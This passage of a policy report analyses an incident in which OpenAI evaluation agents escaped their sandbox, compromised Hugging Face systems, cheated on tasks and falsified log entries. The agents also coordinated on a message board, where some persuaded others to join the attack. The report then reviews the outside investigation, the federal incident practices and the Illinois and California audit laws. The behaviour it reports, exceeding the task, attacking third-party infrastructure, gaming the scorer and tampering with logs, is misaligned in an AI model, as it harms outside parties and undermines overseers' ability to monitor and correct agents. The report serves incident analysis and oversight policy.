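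| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of the shared service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to its agents' activity, and then to the link with Hugging Face |
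| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible.

The agents tried to cheat, especially on tasks that may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. Some agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and joined in anyway, while others refused. Containment also failed because the agents found unknown flaws in the shared service, even though OpenAI had tested the sandbox. Staff saw warning signs in May and June but did not understand them. CyberScoop's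 *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment (the models pursued aims their developer did not intend) as of security.

A misconfigured test, as in the cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google, is a simpler kind of failure. Checking the settings before the run could in principle catch it, but would be less useful against an undiscovered flaw.

OpenAI already had its Preparedness Framework, under which it uses tests like ExploitGym to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. Because those safeguards are added after testing, they do not protect against a model that is already dangerous during the test. ExploitGym also measured whether a model could exploit software, not whether it would stay within its task. OpenAI did not build a test of how often models attack the surrounding infrastructure until after the breach. It then found that the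 rate of such attacks can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the harness and instructions of the public ChatGPT.

OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but they were not running on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it improved its monitoring with hindsight, so this result may overstate how well the monitors would work on a different kind of incident.

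The company now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It also adopted an unusually specific rule that staff are expected to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

### How independent was the outside investigation?

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Dividing 700 by the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched would not give a useful failure rate, because the agents recruited and persuaded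 each other and their failures were therefore far from independent.

OpenAI says the search for solutions online was a primary driver of the incident. Wijk and colleagues, who investigated it, think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because the agents believed it would reject answers they had obtained by cheating. The scorer made no such check, so a score from these runs could have counted cheating as skill.

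The agents had successfully falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, though only on a small scale. This matters for future audits because auditors of AI systems will rely heavily on logs. The investigators also had about 1,300 very long transcripts to review, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

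OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June through 13 July, which left out the first warnings in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded its internal investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. They took no payment but used free computing credits worth roughly $400,000. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some decisions about wording and redactions.

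In ISO/IEC's terminology, the investigation falls somewhere between a first-party and a third-party check. OpenAI could decline to invite the same people next time, as a commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, pointed out. But the commenter's objection that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense" seems too strong, because the report documents serious misbehaviour and discloses its own terms.

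### Ten practices for agents that exceed their task

Experts at IANS, a security research firm, thought OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach left open which standards and controls the industry should adopt (*OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure*, 2026). On 16 October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), partly answered that question by publishing ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents.

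According to National Law Review, the document defines an "SI control incident" as one in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed, and those actions compromise the policies, controls or security measures that the operator uses to limit the task or ensure human oversight. A near-miss is an event that falls short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The AI system is the source of an SI control incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target.

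An action counts as instructed whether the instruction came from the operator or an attacker, so an agent that obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a web page has not caused a control incident. The Hugging Face breach is slightly harder to classify, because one agent stopped over doubts about authorisation and then went ahead when another agent told it to. But the definition covers several agents acting together, and no person told the group to attack Hugging Face, so the breach seems to qualify. The events of May and June probably qualify too, though people could disagree about whether they were "significant".

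The practices fall into five stages, which can be compared with what OpenAI reported:

| Stage | Main practices | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Limit what agents can reach; assess the risk before a run starts | The sandbox had passed tests, but agents in separate sandboxes shared a service |
| Detect | Monitor the model, its software and the network; test the monitors | The monitors of written reasoning were not running |
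| Respond | Preserve evidence; shut down the agents involved and pause similar ones | Staff let the run continue after the alert of 27 June |
| Recover | Verify containment before restarting | Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet on 8 July |
| Report | Tell affected parties and the government; share lessons publicly | OpenAI informed Hugging Face on 20 July and the public a day later |

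The agencies wrote the practices after the breach, so they naturally fit it, but they may not have prevented it. For example, one suggested practice is to replay an incident to check that the new controls would catch it. The agents used a different flaw in July than in June, so OpenAI could have passed a replay of the June events and still suffered the July breach. Working monitors and a pause for similar agents would probably have helped more.

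The practices also do not specify what counts as meeting them. For example, an organisation should be able to block agents "rapidly" and should start a run only when its leaders are satisfied with the risk. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is easier to check, but it applies to only one company. National Law Review nevertheless expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, and the new definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. Courts and insurers could then give the document some force without a new law.

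ExecutiveGov reports that members of a NIST consortium group on agent monitoring and containment gave feedback on the text. MeriTalk reports that NIST also plans to revise SP 800-61, its general guide to incident response. One part would cover cyberattacks on AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Other planned work would cover what developers should log and how to share evidence without exposing sensitive data, but the plan has no deadlines.

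### The turn to outside audits

Illinois has gone further than the federal government by making outside audits compulsory. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, these companies must hire an independent auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with earlier laws, which mainly required developers to disclose how they manage risk.

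California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organisations" to assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the check compulsory? | Yes, every year for large developers | SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme |
| What does the auditor check against? | The Act's requirements, including the developer's own framework | Standards that working groups still have to identify, with metrics and methods from the verification organisations |
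| Who approves the auditor? | No one; the developer hires an auditor that meets the Act's conditions | A state agency designates verification organisations, and auditors join a state register |
| What follows from failure? | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one | Developers have no duty under SB 813 to seek or pass an assessment |

In Illinois, the developer still writes most of what the auditor checks. Its framework must describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces risks and manages models it uses internally, but the Act does not set the thresholds itself. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" and explains any material deviations. The company must publish the report within 30 days, with redactions where necessary. A bad report doesn't stop the company from releasing a model. The Attorney General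 would have to sue for a fine, and a $1 million fine would be 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that must be audited.

Illinois has rules to protect the auditor's independence. The auditor and the company it audits may not have a financial interest in each other, payment can't depend on the result, and the auditor must see unredacted material. These rules are stricter than the terms of the Hugging Face investigation, in which OpenAI controlled the scope.

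California's legislature considered rules closer to an engineering code. An earlier version of SB 813 would have had a state commission write both minimum compliance standards and more demanding safety standards, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A still earlier draft, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had courts presume that developers of certified models had taken reasonable care, similar to the European presumption of conformity. The final law contains neither provision, and gives the state agency until 1 January 2028 to act on how it will select and regulate verification organisations. CIO Dive reports that the auditors' register under AB 1405 has standards for independence, transparency and integrity. These standards cover the auditor's conduct but don't specify how safe a model must be.

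The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary, so no regulator can fine a company for breaking it. It also seems unlikely to replace an Illinois audit, because Illinois lets a developer comply through an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document only if that document requires independent audits.

### What an auditor can certify without a performance standard

An auditor can check whether a company kept its promises even if nobody has agreed what a safe model is. Suppose a framework contains OpenAI's 30-minute rule, and an auditor examines 60 randomly chosen severe alerts. If staff met the deadline every time, the auditor could use the rule of three to certify, with some confidence, that they missed it on no more than about 5 percent of all severe alerts.

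It is harder to judge whether 30 minutes is short enough. In July, more than 50 agents joined the main message board within a few hours of the first message, so a pause after half an hour might have prevented most of the coordination. Faster agents might need a shorter limit. An auditor could point out that a limit is too long, but under a law like Illinois's, the company would still decide what to promise.

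Likewise, an auditor would have reported the missing monitors as a violation if OpenAI had promised to monitor every internal evaluation, but their absence would have been consistent with its framework if it had promised to monitor only training runs and coding agents. In Illinois, the auditor could still recommend closing the gap.

James and Chase Malackowski (2026) argue for auditing anyway in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* They compare the Illinois law with the US securities laws of 1933 and 1934. Congress decided who was qualified to examine companies, rather than which companies were sound, and a profession grew up around the work. The Malackowskis expect AI auditors to develop shared methods, peer review and discipline in the same way. Both founded a company that sells AI assurance, so they would benefit from such a profession.

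Their history also contains an objection to their argument. In their account, people first find a way to measure a technology, and then a profession forms around the measurement. Grain inspectors in Chicago had defined grades, and financial auditors have accounting rules. Illinois has required the audit before anyone has a comparable measure of AI safety, so its first auditors will mostly check paperwork rather than measure safety.

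Even so, checking the paperwork could be worthwhile. Staff at OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the breach, and an outsider with access to the alerts might have asked why the run continued. The Illinois Act also requires each framework to describe how the company incorporates national and international standards. If a good performance standard appears, developers could write it into their frameworks, which would give auditors firmer criteria to check against.

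Finding competent auditors may be difficult in the meantime. Accounting firms know how to check controls but have less experience with frontier models, while specialist laboratories know the models but have less experience checking controls. Malackowski and Malackowski write that many of these laboratories have research relationships with developers and that Illinois forbids this. The Act's wording is narrower, banning a financial interest but allowing payment for services. It is less clear whether free computing credits, like those METR accepted, would count as a financial interest.

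### Accidents as a cause of new rules

Government work on AI safety was already under way when the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. The governor of Illinois had signed SB 315 on 6 July, California's legislature was considering its bills, and NIST had held its workshop on AI incidents in May. The breach did not start this work, but it may have helped it. When SB 813 became law, its author, Jerry McNerney, used his office's announcement, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, to cite that week's news about the dangers of AI agents. The breach's clearest direct effect was inside OpenAI, which stopped work on the model and changed its monitoring rules within weeks.

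Some boiler rules also came before the Brockton explosion, but a boiler explosion is obvious to everyone nearby, while an AI incident can go unnoticed. The alert that led OpenAI to uncover the full problem came 68 days after the agents' first note, and Hugging Face had already noticed the intrusion by then. A similar incident without an outside victim could remain unknown.

Four companies' disclosures are too few to compare developers or to estimate how often safeguards fail. A company with good monitoring may report more incidents than one that rarely looks for them. The disclosures also leave out the attempts that existing safeguards stopped, so they can't show how much harm current practice prevents. Most of what is known about the incidents' causes comes from the companies themselves.

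Better reporting could fill part of this gap. The October practices recommend that developers share control incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA, but don't require it. Illinois requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but that is a much narrower category. The definition mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the Hugging Face breach would qualify. Illinois will publish its first anonymous, aggregated summary of reported incidents by 1 January 2029.
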